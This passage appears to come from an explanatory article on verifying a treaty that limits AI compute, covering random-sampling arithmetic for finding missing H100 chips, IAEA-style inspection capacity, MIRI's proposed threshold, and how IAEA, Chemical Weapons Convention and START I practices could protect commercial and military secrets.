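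The number of random checks inspectors need depends on the smallest violation they have to catch. Suppose 28,000 H100s had disappeared from the stock listed on a register of 20 million chips, enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in a year. About 2,100 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 16 chips had disappeared, inspectors would need 3.7 million checks for the same chance.

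An agency the size of the IAEA could verify a treaty about the largest training runs, because it could concentrate on perhaps a few dozen very large sites and check the rest by sampling. MIRI's threshold would cover clusters as small as those in well-funded university laboratories, and the agency would depend heavily on national police and tax authorities to find them. MIRI's researchers accept that this threshold would be difficult to enforce.

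### Commercial and military secrets

The IAEA's model agreement contains several protections that a compute treaty could copy. Inspectors may ask only for the information they need, and they must keep it confidential. A government can show them sensitive designs on the premises instead of handing over copies. It can also ask for a special zone around a secret industrial process, so that inspectors measure what goes in and out without seeing the process. At a data center, inspectors could count the chips entering and leaving a hall without examining the software.

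The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors more information than it gives other governments. Any member can request a list of Schedule 2 plants with their names, addresses and main activities, but it does not receive the plants' production capacities. A compute treaty could share addresses in the same way and give chip counts only to inspectors.

These protections would probably satisfy a company that worried only about disclosing its chip counts, but they may not be enough when inspectors monitor training runs. MIRI's draft would require companies to report the code and data for each run above 10^22 operations and give inspectors supervised access to the data. The researchers admit this could leak sensitive information. An AI company's methods are also easier to steal than a chemical plant's, because a thief can copy them in minutes and use them on any large cluster.

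Governments have their own reason to keep locations secret, since declaring their clusters would give rivals a list of targets. MIRI's draft would gather chips into fewer buildings partly to make them easier to disable, and as a last resort it would allow members to attack a site where someone was building superintelligence. However, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their missile sites under START I, in a classified agreement, and the largest data centers are already visible from space. Declarations would reveal more about medium-sized sites, which rivals would have the most trouble finding themselves.
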